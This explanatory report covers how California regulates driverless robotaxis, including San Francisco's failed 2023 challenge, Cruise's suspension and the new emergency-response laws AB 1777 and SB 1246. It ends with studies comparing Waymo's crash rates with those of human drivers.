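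On 7 August, three days before the vote, the commission held a hearing on emergency crews. Nicholson, the fire chief, presented her department's 55 reports. She testified that a fire can double in size in a minute, and that some cars had interfered with a scene for 30 minutes while staff at the control center made suggestions. Her deputy, Darius Luttropp, said the companies expected crews to phone them, although most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. Waymo testified that its staff had needed to retrieve a car 58 times, taking 10 minutes on average. The city later objected that this count left out cars that blocked a crew and then moved without a retrieval team.

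At least four commissioners attended the hearing, but it was part of a separate proceeding. According to the city, none of this testimony formally counted in the commission's review of the two applications.

### The vote of 10 August

The commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one. Both could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The vote let them charge fares, which gave them a reason to run many more cars. Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Waymo then had 250 cars in the city, and Cruise had 300 at night and 100 by day. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that Cruise's chief executive had told investors the fleets would grow to thousands.

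The commission approved the companies' applications mainly because they had followed its rules. "These resolutions are before us because these carriers satisfy our rules," said Commissioner John Reynolds. Staff had found Waymo's application complete and its passenger safety plan reasonable, and the 2020 rules required little more. The commission deferred to the DMV on driving. Because the DMV had approved driving throughout the city at all hours, the commission would not shrink that area or cap the fleet.

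The commissioners found the incidents the city cited concerning but, as in the earlier ruling on data, treated them as anecdotes too weak to change the outcome. Federal crash reports showed no injuries in collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in California. San Francisco counted at least four Waymo collisions with injuries, but all four cars had a safety driver on board, and in three cases a human driver had rear-ended the Waymo car. The commission also noted that it could tighten its rules later and apply them to existing permits.

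Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the only vote against approval, wanted the companies to first explain why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews. Reynolds voted in favor and said he believed the technology could make roads safer, but he acknowledged in the press release (CPUC, 2023) that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

The commission wrote that passenger safety and public safety depend on each other, but it approved the service based largely on a plan for passenger safety. It relied on the DMV for everyone else's safety, and the DMV had given its approval nine months earlier, before most of the fire department's reports. As a result, no agency in August 2023 had to decide whether delays to fire engines justified a smaller fleet.

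### The stay, the rehearing and the court

On 16 August the city requested a stay, an order that would suspend the approvals while the city challenged them. The San Francisco City Attorney (2023) argued that the harm to the city outweighed what a short pause would cost the companies. By late October the commission had not acted on the request.

The city applied for a rehearing on 11 September and began by challenging the procedure. The commission's rules describe advice letters as a quick review for requests it expects to be uncontroversial, and they allow no hearing of evidence. The hours of public comment before the vote suggested that this request was controversial.

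The city also argued that the commission had neglected a legal duty. The law that lets it regulate hired cars names public safety as one of its purposes, and in the city's view the commission could not serve that purpose by checking that an application was complete. The commission could have attached conditions to the permits, or amended its 2020 rules if they prevented this.

The last argument relied on California's environmental law, which requires agencies to study a project's likely effects before approving it. Those effects include poor emergency access as well as pollution, so the city could present blocked fire engines as an environmental problem. The city also cited research suggesting that ride-hailing adds car trips by drawing people away from transit, cycling and walking.

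The commission refused the rehearing on 8 November, after modifying what its approval said about environmental review. The city went to court the next month. At a hearing in November 2024, the city's lawyers argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

On 14 January 2025 the California Court of Appeal ruled for the commission. The court could overturn the commission's decision only if no reasonable person could have reached it, according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie. The judges accepted that the DMV knew far more about the cars' safety than the commission did, and that the recorded incidents with driverless Waymo cars were few and relatively minor. They also rejected the city's estimate that self-driving cars crash more often than human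 drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the estimate extrapolated from limited data and ignored factors such as whether people were driving in rural areas. The environmental claims went separately to the California Supreme Court.

The judges noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 rules, presumably meaning in court, since the City and County of San Francisco had asked the commission to reconsider them on environmental grounds. The best time to contest the rules was therefore more than a year before the fire department's earliest published report.

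Los Angeles also failed to block Waymo's expansion. In March 2024, staff at the CPUC (2024) approved the company's expansion to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula over five protests, four of them from local public bodies. Under the CPUC's advice letter process, staff can approve an expansion without a vote by the commissioners, who later upheld this one. Los Angeles then sought a rehearing, which the commissioners refused in *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (CPUC, 2024). They reasoned that their 2020 decision covered all of California, so they did not need a new proceeding for each locality. Los Angeles had also asked them to wait for a federal investigation of Waymo, but they saw no reason to stop the cars when NHTSA had not. Waymo's expansion of August 2026 went through the same advice letter process (CPUC, 2026).

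San Francisco's officials may have more influence over the next set of rules, because the commission has now requested the kind of evidence it discounted in 2023. In January 2026, a judge at the commission asked how the cars that stopped during the December blackout had affected police and fire services, and the SFMTA (2026) was among those that filed comments.

### The end of Cruise

Cruise lost its permits before the commission had ruled on the rehearing. In the disruption that followed the August vote, a line of Cruise cars also stalled in North Beach. The DMV's only formal penalties at the time were suspending or revoking a permit, so according to the California Assembly, it negotiated a halving of Cruise's fleet instead.

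The crash of 2 October happened at Fifth and Market streets, according to KQED. After the Cruise car hit the woman and stopped, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over while she was pinned beneath the car. The car dragged her at up to 7 miles per hour, Smart Cities Dive reported. Its attempt to clear the lane caused severe injuries, a different problem from the one San Francisco's fire crews had mostly complained about, which was cars that would not get out of the way.

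The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the mayor's office, the DMV, NHTSA and other agencies to show them a video of the crash, but some officials did not see the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had left it out of the footage. A law firm that investigated for Cruise found that the company had intended to play the full video at every meeting, but that connection problems sometimes stopped it, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise had also told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman. Even if a bad connection explains the missing footage, it doesn't explain why Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging. The law firm also criticized the company's "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to a second report by Fortune (2024).

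The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required immediate action. The suspension had no end date, and some later accounts call it a revocation. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Under the CPUC's rules, the DMV's decision automatically suspended the driverless passenger service that the commission had approved in August.

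Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California. Its owner, General Motors, announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that the service would not return.

### Did the city bring Cruise down?

In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu said the suspension "vindicates" the city's safety concerns. The first reason the DMV gave was the cars' performance, which the city had been complaining about all year. The city can also reasonably claim some credit for the August fleet cut, which followed the kind of blockages its fire crews had been reporting.

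The suspension is harder to credit to the city. The DMV's statement does not mention the city's objections, and two of its four grounds concern what Cruise or its staff did or said. The commission had approved Cruise and Waymo on the same day, and San Francisco filed similar applications for rehearing against both. Waymo kept its permits and has since expanded across California. The main difference is that Cruise had a severe crash and did not tell regulators everything about it.

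Winning the August vote might not have helped the city prevent the crash either. Cruise could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, and by October it had agreed to halve its fleet. The city's complaints may have made the DMV quicker to distrust the company, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### How other places divide the power

| Place | Who lets robotaxis operate | What a city can do |
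|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV licenses the cars and the CPUC licenses the passenger service | Comment, protest, sue and enforce traffic law |
| Texas before the 2026 rules | Companies needed no special state license | Keep records, train crews and ask companies to cooperate |
| Texas under the 2026 rules | The state licenses operators and requires emergency response plans | The same, but with a state licensing agency to complain to |
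| New York in 2025 | State law required a driver at the wheel | New York City issued its own testing permits |
| Britain | The national government, under a 2024 act | Refuse consent to a taxi-like service |

Before 2026, Austin had no power over these vehicles and no state licensing agency to petition. The new rules that EMS1 describes rest on a law Texas passed in 2025. Earlier complaints may have prompted that law, but the March 2026 shooting on West Sixth Street can't have. The city can now take its log to an agency with power over a company's license, but it still has no say over how many cars operate or where.

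Some states have done less than California to regulate robotaxis. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, contrasts California, which has special rules for them, with Arizona, which applies its existing ride-hailing rules.

New York State held robotaxis back with an old traffic rule that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In August 2025, New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars with a specialist in the driver's seat. The city had its own permit process, but Moe and Andrews note in *Make Room for Robots* that it required little more than operators' certification that they followed industry best practices.

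Of these examples, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local bodies the most formal power. The national government grants permits for automated passenger services, but a service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the authority that licenses taxis in the area, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be substantially affected. A fire service can therefore raise concerns before a permit is granted, but the government doesn't have to follow its advice. Of these bodies, only the taxi licensing authority has a veto, and it may also hear from taxi drivers worried about their income.

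### What cities can do about pavement robots

American cities have much more control over delivery robots, because they already manage sidewalks through permits for businesses such as food carts and cafés. Los Angeles sets speed limits and weight caps for the robots and requires companies to share data. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes, according to Moe and Andrews.

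In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the city's robot program by mid-April 2026. Over a quarter also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and robots blocking wheelchairs. That February, an alderman in one of the 14 pilot neighborhoods had announced he would block further expansion there. San Francisco's fire chief brought a comparable record of incidents to the state in 2023, and the state commission approved the robotaxi expansion three days later. Chicago's robots were not obviously more dangerous than robotaxis, but local politicians had authority over them.

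This power makes it easy to stop a service before anyone has weighed its benefits. The people who sign a petition are probably those the robots have annoyed, while a housebound customer who depends on deliveries may never hear of the petition. Moe and Andrews argue against bans partly for this reason. They recommend that cities use permits and contracts to require incident reports, accessibility checks and information about remote staffing, none of which needs new state or federal law.

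Cities can sometimes act even where a higher government has preempted them. The Federal Aviation Administration controls drone flights, but Princeton, Texas, used local ordinances to set operating hours for drone delivery hubs. If state law allows it, a city might also set hours for the depots where robotaxis park and charge. That could reduce noise at night, but it would not help when a stalled car blocks a fire engine.

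### Should cities have more say?

Waymo's approved territory in California covers 18 counties, and one trip can pass through several cities. If each city set its own fleet cap, operating hours and data format, companies would have to follow dozens of different rules. State agencies also have more technical expertise than most cities could afford. And if one city could veto a service, its politicians could block it for residents who want it, including some of the blind and disabled people whose organizations supported Waymo. Local objectors can also have a commercial interest, as with the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, which protested against Waymo's expansion in 2024.

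The argument for consistent rules across cities is weaker for robotaxis than for ordinary cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* points out that a fleet owner can follow complex rules more easily than individual car owners can. A robotaxi's software already has to apply different speed limits on different streets. The article also warns that new rules become harder to impose once a service is widespread and popular, as many cities learned from Uber. A state that preempts its cities should therefore write its own rules early, but California approved the San Francisco expansion before it had finished writing them.

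Cities know their streets and bear much of the disruption when a car blocks one. San Francisco has more than 400 light rail crossings where a car must rely on stop or yield signs, and the city says a 15-minute delay to one train can disrupt service for hours. The city's firefighters and dispatchers have to deal with stalled cars, but the state decides how many cars can operate. A state that checks only whether a permit application is complete has little reason to consider these problems.

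The state could have imposed most of what San Francisco wanted in 2023 without giving the city a veto. San Francisco wanted data on unplanned stops, gradual expansion, and limits on service at the busiest times and in the busiest places. Los Angeles wanted the state to set uniform performance standards before Waymo expanded. California could keep one set of rules and still require its agencies to respond to local evidence before each expansion, with reasons that address conditions in that city.

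## What tools have emergency crews and regulators been given?

On 24 October 2023, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, San Francisco officials briefed the county transportation authority's board on driverless cars. Their slides, *San Francisco’s Experience with Driverless AVs* (SFCTA, 2023), list six requests that the city's fire, police and transport agencies had made to the companies. The agencies wanted the cars to avoid active emergency scenes, stop interfering around fire stations, keep a greater distance from crews and their equipment, and leave scenes faster. They also wanted firefighters to be able to move the cars, and wanted better responses to hand signals and to people at the scene.

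The companies could refuse all of these requests. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), or AB 1777, made several of them legal duties from 1 July 2026. The DMV wrote these duties into its permit rules on 28 April 2026 and gave itself new powers over the companies. Another law, SB 1246, takes effect in July 2028.

| Request in October 2023 | Closest tool in California law | What is still missing |
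|---|---|---|
| Avoid active emergency scenes | Emergency geofencing | Nothing happens until an official sends a message |
| Don't interfere around fire stations | None | Any rule about stations |
| Keep a greater distance from crews | Officials choose the size of the geofenced area | A minimum distance that applies without a message |
| Leave emergency scenes faster | Companies have two minutes to direct their cars out | A deadline for the cars to be gone |
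| Let firefighters move the cars | Access to the manual override, with training | A duty to build an override into every car |
| Respond better to hand signals and people at the scene | A voice link that connects within 30 seconds | A test of whether cars obey hand signals |

Geofencing can't easily stop autonomous cars from blocking fire station doors, as Waymo cars did twice at Engine 2's station in June 2023. A geofencing message has to concern an emergency, which AB 1777 defines as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action", so a fire department can't use one to keep cars away from a station permanently. It could send a message each time an alarm sounds, but the company would have two minutes to react, and the engine should have left by then.

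Companies are still mostly responsible for making sure their cars respond to hand signals. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it designed its software to follow the state's traffic code and local ordinances. The DMV does not separately test whether a car stops for a raised hand.

A stricter draft of AB 1777, which the California Legislature was considering in May 2024, contained two requirements that are not in the final law. Each car would have had to show people at least 100 feet away that it would stay put, that a remote employee was dealing with it, or that it was following an official's directions. Such a signal might have helped the deputy constable in Dallas. If a software error caused a traffic violation, the company would also have had to correct the error within 60 days of the conviction.

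### Reaching a person

On 10 August 2023, within hours of the state's vote to expand robotaxi service, firefighters at 24th and Valencia streets tried to talk to a robotaxi company through one of its cars. SFCTA's slides quote them as saying, "Hello, we can't hear you. Can you increase the volume?"

AB 1777 gives officials two ways to reach a company. Each company must run a free emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to a remote employee within 30 seconds, so a firefighter without a phone can still get through.

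However the official reaches the employee, the employee must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. In 2023, Waymo told Truck 5's crew that nobody could move the car. If the company gave that answer now, it would be admitting that it was breaking the law.

Thirty seconds is a demanding standard compared with the 53 minutes a dispatcher spent on hold during the December 2025 blackout, but it is hard for outsiders to check. In June 2025, the SFMTA and the city's police and fire departments pointed out that the DMV's draft rules didn't require companies to submit data on how often they met the standard. The draft also required a backup network for the company's link to its cars, but not for the link emergency officials would use. The DMV left both gaps in the final rules for deployed fleets.

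The DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with these duties. But deployment permits don't expire, so a company that already has one must certify this only when it wants to expand the permit or have it reinstated after a suspension. Waymo still has a strong incentive to comply, because it keeps expanding. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a company that breaks the rules.

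### Moving the car by hand

Under AB 1777, if a driverless car has an override system that lets someone on board move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to that system in an emergency and train them to use it. The provision doesn't name ambulance crews, although they count as emergency officials elsewhere in the law. Under this law, an ambulance crew facing a car like the one on Nueces Street in Austin could call the company but would have no clear right to use the override.

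The law does not require a company to install an override, so it leaves out cars like Zoox's, which have no steering wheel. According to the California State Senate, an early version of SB 1246 would have required every commercial driverless vehicle to have an emergency steering wheel. Legislators settled on a weaker requirement. From July 2028, remote staff must be able to switch off a car without manual controls, drive it as officials direct, or put it into neutral so that officials can move it. If none of this gets the car out of the way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck.

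AB 1777 also exempts most driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the voice device and override provisions. California's April 2026 rules opened the state's roads to these trucks. A crew blocked by one can still phone the company or send a geofencing message. The DMV may write further rules for trucks.

### Keeping a fleet out of an area

By October 2023, San Francisco's emergency management department was sending companies electronic notices of active fires that gave the location and how far away to stay. AB 1777 gave such messages legal force. An emergency official, such as a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter, can send a company an emergency geofencing message that identifies a place by address, intersection or coordinates. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

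A city needs to prepare for this before its first emergency. Once an official tells a company that they want to start sending it messages, the company has 30 business days to explain how. A department that has not asked might not know where to send a message during a fire.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and neither the April regulation nor AB 1777 sets a time by which the street must be clear. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release about the regulation, does warn that cars already inside the zone must leave and that violations could lead to restrictions or suspension. A fixed deadline for leaving might be unsafe, since a car may be carrying a passenger or be boxed in by fire engines, but the DMV could have required companies to report how long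 their cars took to leave.

San Francisco and the DMV also disagreed about how a zone should end. Under AB 1777, the official sets a duration at the start and can extend it. The DMV's 2025 draft would have kept each zone in force until the requesting agency cleared it. The SFMTA objected that this would burden dispatchers and that several agencies may respond to one emergency. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department accepted comments of this kind and restored the law's wording.

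In San Francisco's version, zones expire, so streets don't stay closed to robotaxis for days if a dispatcher forgets to reopen them. But a zone can expire while the fire is still burning, so a crew that underestimates a fire has to remember to extend the zone when the crew is busiest.

### A ticket without a fine

To issue a notice of noncompliance, a police officer records the alleged violation, time, place and license plate, and confirms that the software was driving. If the officer has stopped the car, he or she leaves the notice where the registration papers are kept or gives it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer saw driving that could have injured someone and marked the notice for priority review.

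Police could start issuing these notices on 1 July 2026, not on 1 January as the California Assembly states. AB 1777 sets no calendar date for the notices and delays the provision until the DMV has issued rules. The DMV adopted those rules in April, and they allow notices "commencing July 1, 2026".

The notice, which officials sometimes call a citation, carries no set fine. It creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their license, but the California Assembly found it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do with a notice. It also pointed out that police have no obvious way to check that a company has passed a notice on to the DMV. The rules partly solve this by requiring an officer who did not stop the car to send copies to both the company and the DMV. After a traffic stop, the DMV still depends on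 the company to forward the notice.

San Francisco's police objected that the form relies on written descriptions but leaves little space for them. The city wanted something closer to an ordinary traffic ticket, with more boxes to check. If a notice takes longer to write than a ticket, officers will probably write fewer notices, and the DMV will have less evidence than it would about a human driver who drove the same way. The SFMTA also wanted companies to report tickets from speed cameras and other automated systems, but the final rules for deployed fleets don't require this.

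Firefighters generally can't issue these notices, because the issuing officer must be a peace officer under California law and must have seen the violation. If a robotaxi drove over a fire hose, for example, the fire captain would need a police officer who had seen it happen.

### Restrictions short of a suspension

The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars in a particular area, whereas with Cruise it had to negotiate a smaller fleet. It can also limit the streets, types of road, weather or hours in which the cars operate, or require a test driver or support worker on board. Barring Waymo from freeways in November 2026 is an example of a restriction by type of road.

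The California DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before restricting a company's permit under its general grounds. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury, or of making a severe injury worse, before an investigation can finish. The part about making an injury worse could cover cars that repeatedly delay ambulances, even if they never hit anyone. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime. It ends when the company satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

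Outsiders can supply evidence for a restriction, though they can't impose one themselves. The DMV may demand information from a company after a notice of noncompliance or a credible report from a local agency or the public. It may also act on incidents it finds on publicly accessible platforms, which presumably include social media. A company that ignores a demand for information can lose its permit. This gives police and residents a formal route they lacked in 2023, though the DMV still decides which reports to pursue.

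The rules also changed how companies enter the market. Before deploying ordinary cars, a company must test them for at least 50,000 miles across the conditions in which it plans to operate. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The SFMTA complained that the DMV had set no thresholds for safety cases to meet. Cities get written notice of where and when the cars will run and whom to contact, but companies don't need their consent.

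### Someone who comes to the scene

None of these rules requires a company to send anyone to a crashed or stalled car. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, made this the cities' main argument for SB 1246, saying that local emergency workers could be left to deal with the car themselves. Conklin lobbies for Cal Cities, the association of California's cities.

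Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. Its new duties and penalties begin on 1 July 2028, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), so they cannot help a crew that meets a stalled robotaxi before then.

The law creates the role of local incident technician, a person who comes to the scene for the company and has the authority and ability to drive the car away or tow it. The company must send one immediately when it learns that a car is stuck or blocking traffic, or when an official, a traffic or parking officer, or a 911 center requests one. Technicians may work for the company or for a contractor, such as a towing company that already has agreements with public agencies.

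Several provisions respond to problems seen in the December 2025 blackout. If a shared failure immobilizes a large part of a fleet, the company must immediately tell local dispatchers where the affected cars are and what state they are in. It must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at once, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request for help. But the company estimates that number itself, and a widespread failure of the mobile network can excuse it from the staffing duty.

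Remote drivers must work in the United States and hold a license valid in California. The California Assembly had learned from the DMV that the April rules accept foreign licenses, so companies could use remote staff abroad. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, said an earlier version would have applied the location rule to remote assistants and technicians as well. The final rule covers only remote drivers. Waymo says it has none, so the people who advise its cars can still work abroad.

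A city attorney or county counsel can also sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it fails to dispatch a technician or give the required warning of a fleetwide failure. If a commercial driverless vehicle obstructs or interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes, the penalty can reach $10,000 per vehicle. The money goes to the city or county that sued. The court must consider how serious the incident was and whether it was part of a pattern, and may consider causes outside the company's control.

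The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. If a crew spends its first 20 minutes waving at the car, or forgets to make the request, the city may lose its case. Thirty minutes is also a very long time in an emergency. The blockages on Nueces Street, in Dallas and at Engine 2's station all ended within ten minutes, so the larger penalty would not have applied to any of them.

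### Is the new law too rigid?

Labor unions and emergency workers were the main supporters of SB 1246. Senator Dave Cortese's press release, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the service workers' union SEIU California as the bill's sponsor and organizations of police chiefs, highway patrol officers, firefighters and transit workers among its backers. Cortese argued that crews needed a direct line to someone who could act, "not a corporate voicemail". His best example is a grass fire near Redwood City in August 2025, where a driverless car got stranded and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get in and move it.

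Another of his examples is wrong. According to the release, the San Francisco blackout reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, but that is roughly the number of stops, not vehicles. The unions may also have wanted to protect jobs, not only improve emergency response. The law's preamble lists the loss of transportation jobs among its concerns, and requiring more staff makes driverless service more expensive.

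The main objection came from Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, it endorsed the aim of safer automated driving but criticized several fixed requirements. It objected to requiring at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, because this ignored how often the cars needed help and the difference between driving a car and advising it. It also objected to applying a 10-minute response time regardless of geography or traffic, and called the requirement for a California license arbitrary.

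The staffing ratio of one remote agent for every three cars was a bad idea. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026 and would have needed 1,000, most of whom would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day. A requirement to answer quickly sets the result companies must achieve and lets each one work out how many people it needs.

Legislators seem to have accepted much of this criticism. A version of the bill that the California Legislature later analyzed changed the 10-minute promise in Senator Dave Cortese's *No Driver, No Oversight?* to 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time. The final law has neither a fixed response time nor the staffing ratio. It requires the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028, taking into account factors such as location, traffic and fleet size.

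The drawback of this flexibility is that the $5,000 penalty applies to a failure to dispatch a technician, not to a late arrival. A company that immediately sends someone from 25 minutes away may owe nothing, even if the DMV's guideline turns out to be 15 minutes.

The concern that SB 1246 duplicates the DMV's new April rules is partly right. The bill repeats all of AB 1777's section on phone lines and geofencing, and it requires quarterly records on immobilized cars when companies already report immobilizations to the DMV. But the DMV's rules don't require an on-site technician or let cities seek penalties, the provisions that cities and emergency workers most wanted.

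### From a captain's message to an empty street

Suppose a captain arrives at an apartment fire in San Francisco after July 2026. Several robotaxis are nearby, and one has stopped across the street where the next engine needs to park. The deadlines below come from the law, and the other times are assumptions. One assumption is that getting into the car and driving it away takes 90 seconds, about as long as the police officer on Nueces Street needed.

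| Time (min:sec) | Who must act | What happens | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks earlier | The company | Explains how to send it geofencing messages | 30 business days after the official's notice |
| 0:00 | The captain or a dispatcher | Sends the location and duration of the zone | None |
| 2:00 | The company | Directs its cars to leave or avoid the zone | Two minutes from receipt |
| 2:00 to 4:00 | The cars' software, with remote staff if needed | Most cars drive out and others take another route | None |
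| 4:00 | A firefighter | Finds one car still there and uses its voice device | None |
| 4:30 | A remote employee | Answers | 30 seconds |
| 6:00 | The firefighter and the employee | The employee releases the car and the firefighter moves it | None |

The street takes six minutes to empty, which is a long time at a fire that can double in size in one minute. Legal deadlines cover only two and a half of those six minutes.

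The crew could do better by contacting the company about the blocking car straight away, while a dispatcher sends the geofencing message. Under the same assumptions, the car would be out of the way after two minutes. Geofencing is most useful against cars that have not yet arrived, so dispatchers should ideally send the message while the first engine is still on its way.

If the firefighter can't move the car at 6:00, the law provides little further help until July 2028. After that date, the captain can request a technician, and the company must dispatch one immediately. The larger penalty is possible only after 36:00. The captain must also track when the zone expires. If the message specified an hour and the fire takes two, the cars can return after the first hour unless someone extends the zone.

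### Who has the last word at the scene?

AB 1777 requires that a remote employee be able to move a car as an official directs, but it does not expressly order the employee to do so. A company would have trouble defending a refusal like the one a San Francisco crew met in April 2023, and the DMV could punish the company afterwards, but the crew still could not overrule the remote employee.

The manual override comes closest to giving the crew control, because a firefighter at the wheel decides where the car goes. Under Waymo's 2025 guide, however, the firefighter cannot drive until the company's staff authorize manual mode. AB 1777 requires access in an emergency but does not specify whether a company may keep that step. Removing it would be risky because a code known to thousands of responders would probably leak. Fire departments already have keys that take over the elevators in many buildings,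 which carries a similar risk, and regulators could consider an equivalent for robotaxis.

A company must obey a geofencing message. The official who sends it needs no approval from the DMV, and the company can't refuse because it thinks the fire is too small. But the official can't see whether the fleet has turned around. Until July 2028, when companies must start acknowledging each message within two minutes, the official may not even know that the message arrived. AB 1777 already requires each company to monitor its cars continuously, so sharing their positions with dispatchers during an emergency would need little new technology, but SB 1246 requires companies to do so only for fleetwide failures.

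The phone line, the voice device and the request for a technician all depend on the company's staff doing what the crew needs. They are still a large improvement on 2023, when crews had no legal right to a prompt answer. A captain who wants fewer robotaxis downtown has to persuade the DMV, which can now reduce the size of a fleet in that district alone.

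## Have outside interventions made driverless fleets safer?

A driverless fleet can become safer in three senses. Its cars can crash less often per mile, obstruct other people less often per mile, or cause less trouble in total for the city. Researchers have measured crashes in detail, but nobody outside the companies can yet calculate how often the cars obstruct people per mile. Even if both rates fall, the total trouble can rise as the fleet grows.

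### Crashes per mile

The most thorough independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report minor scrapes that human drivers would rarely report to the police, so simply comparing those reports with police records would make robotaxis look worse than they are. The researchers tried to correct for this by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, leaving aside the cost of damaged sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars drove about 50 million miles in that period.

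| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Across all four areas, Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Using crashes from every company that reports them, Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone.

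Jang's work also shows a weakness in judging crashes by their descriptions, which the companies write. Jang had an AI model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. Some of these reports named a police agency outside the description. In 46% of those crashes, the description never mentioned the police and the model judged the crash too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues may have missed some crashes for the same reason, but Waymo's rate would have to more than triple to reach the rate for human drivers.

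Waymo's newer figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the estimate for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo puts their rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Even against the lower estimate, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

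Insurance records show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong, but it doesn't show that outsiders are the reason. The IIHS data end before California's new rules for emergencies took effect. Years before San Francisco's firefighters began to complain, a 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had a crash rate 64% lower than that of human drivers.

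Removing Cruise may have made more difference. Cruise's driverless cars had 38 crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study in 2023 before the company lost its permits that October, while Waymo's had 16 in the whole year. But the study had no mileage for Cruise, so it can't show whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile.

### Harm without a collision

Koopman has long argued that a low crash rate is not enough to make a robotaxi safe. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the problem to how engineers define safety. One widely used standard for road vehicles defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm as physical injury to people. It also assumes the danger comes from a malfunction. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine has injured nobody directly and may be working as designed, so a company that follows this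 standard could overlook the delay.

Koopman and the law professor Widen propose counting any "adverse outcome" as a loss, including harm to society. They would also require an acceptably safe system to satisfy a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no danger of a collision. Another constraint might keep robotaxis off a street where one is already stuck.

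Constraints matter because a fall in total deaths can hide a shift in risk from some people to others. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it despite the lives it saved, and pedestrians would have the best reason to object.

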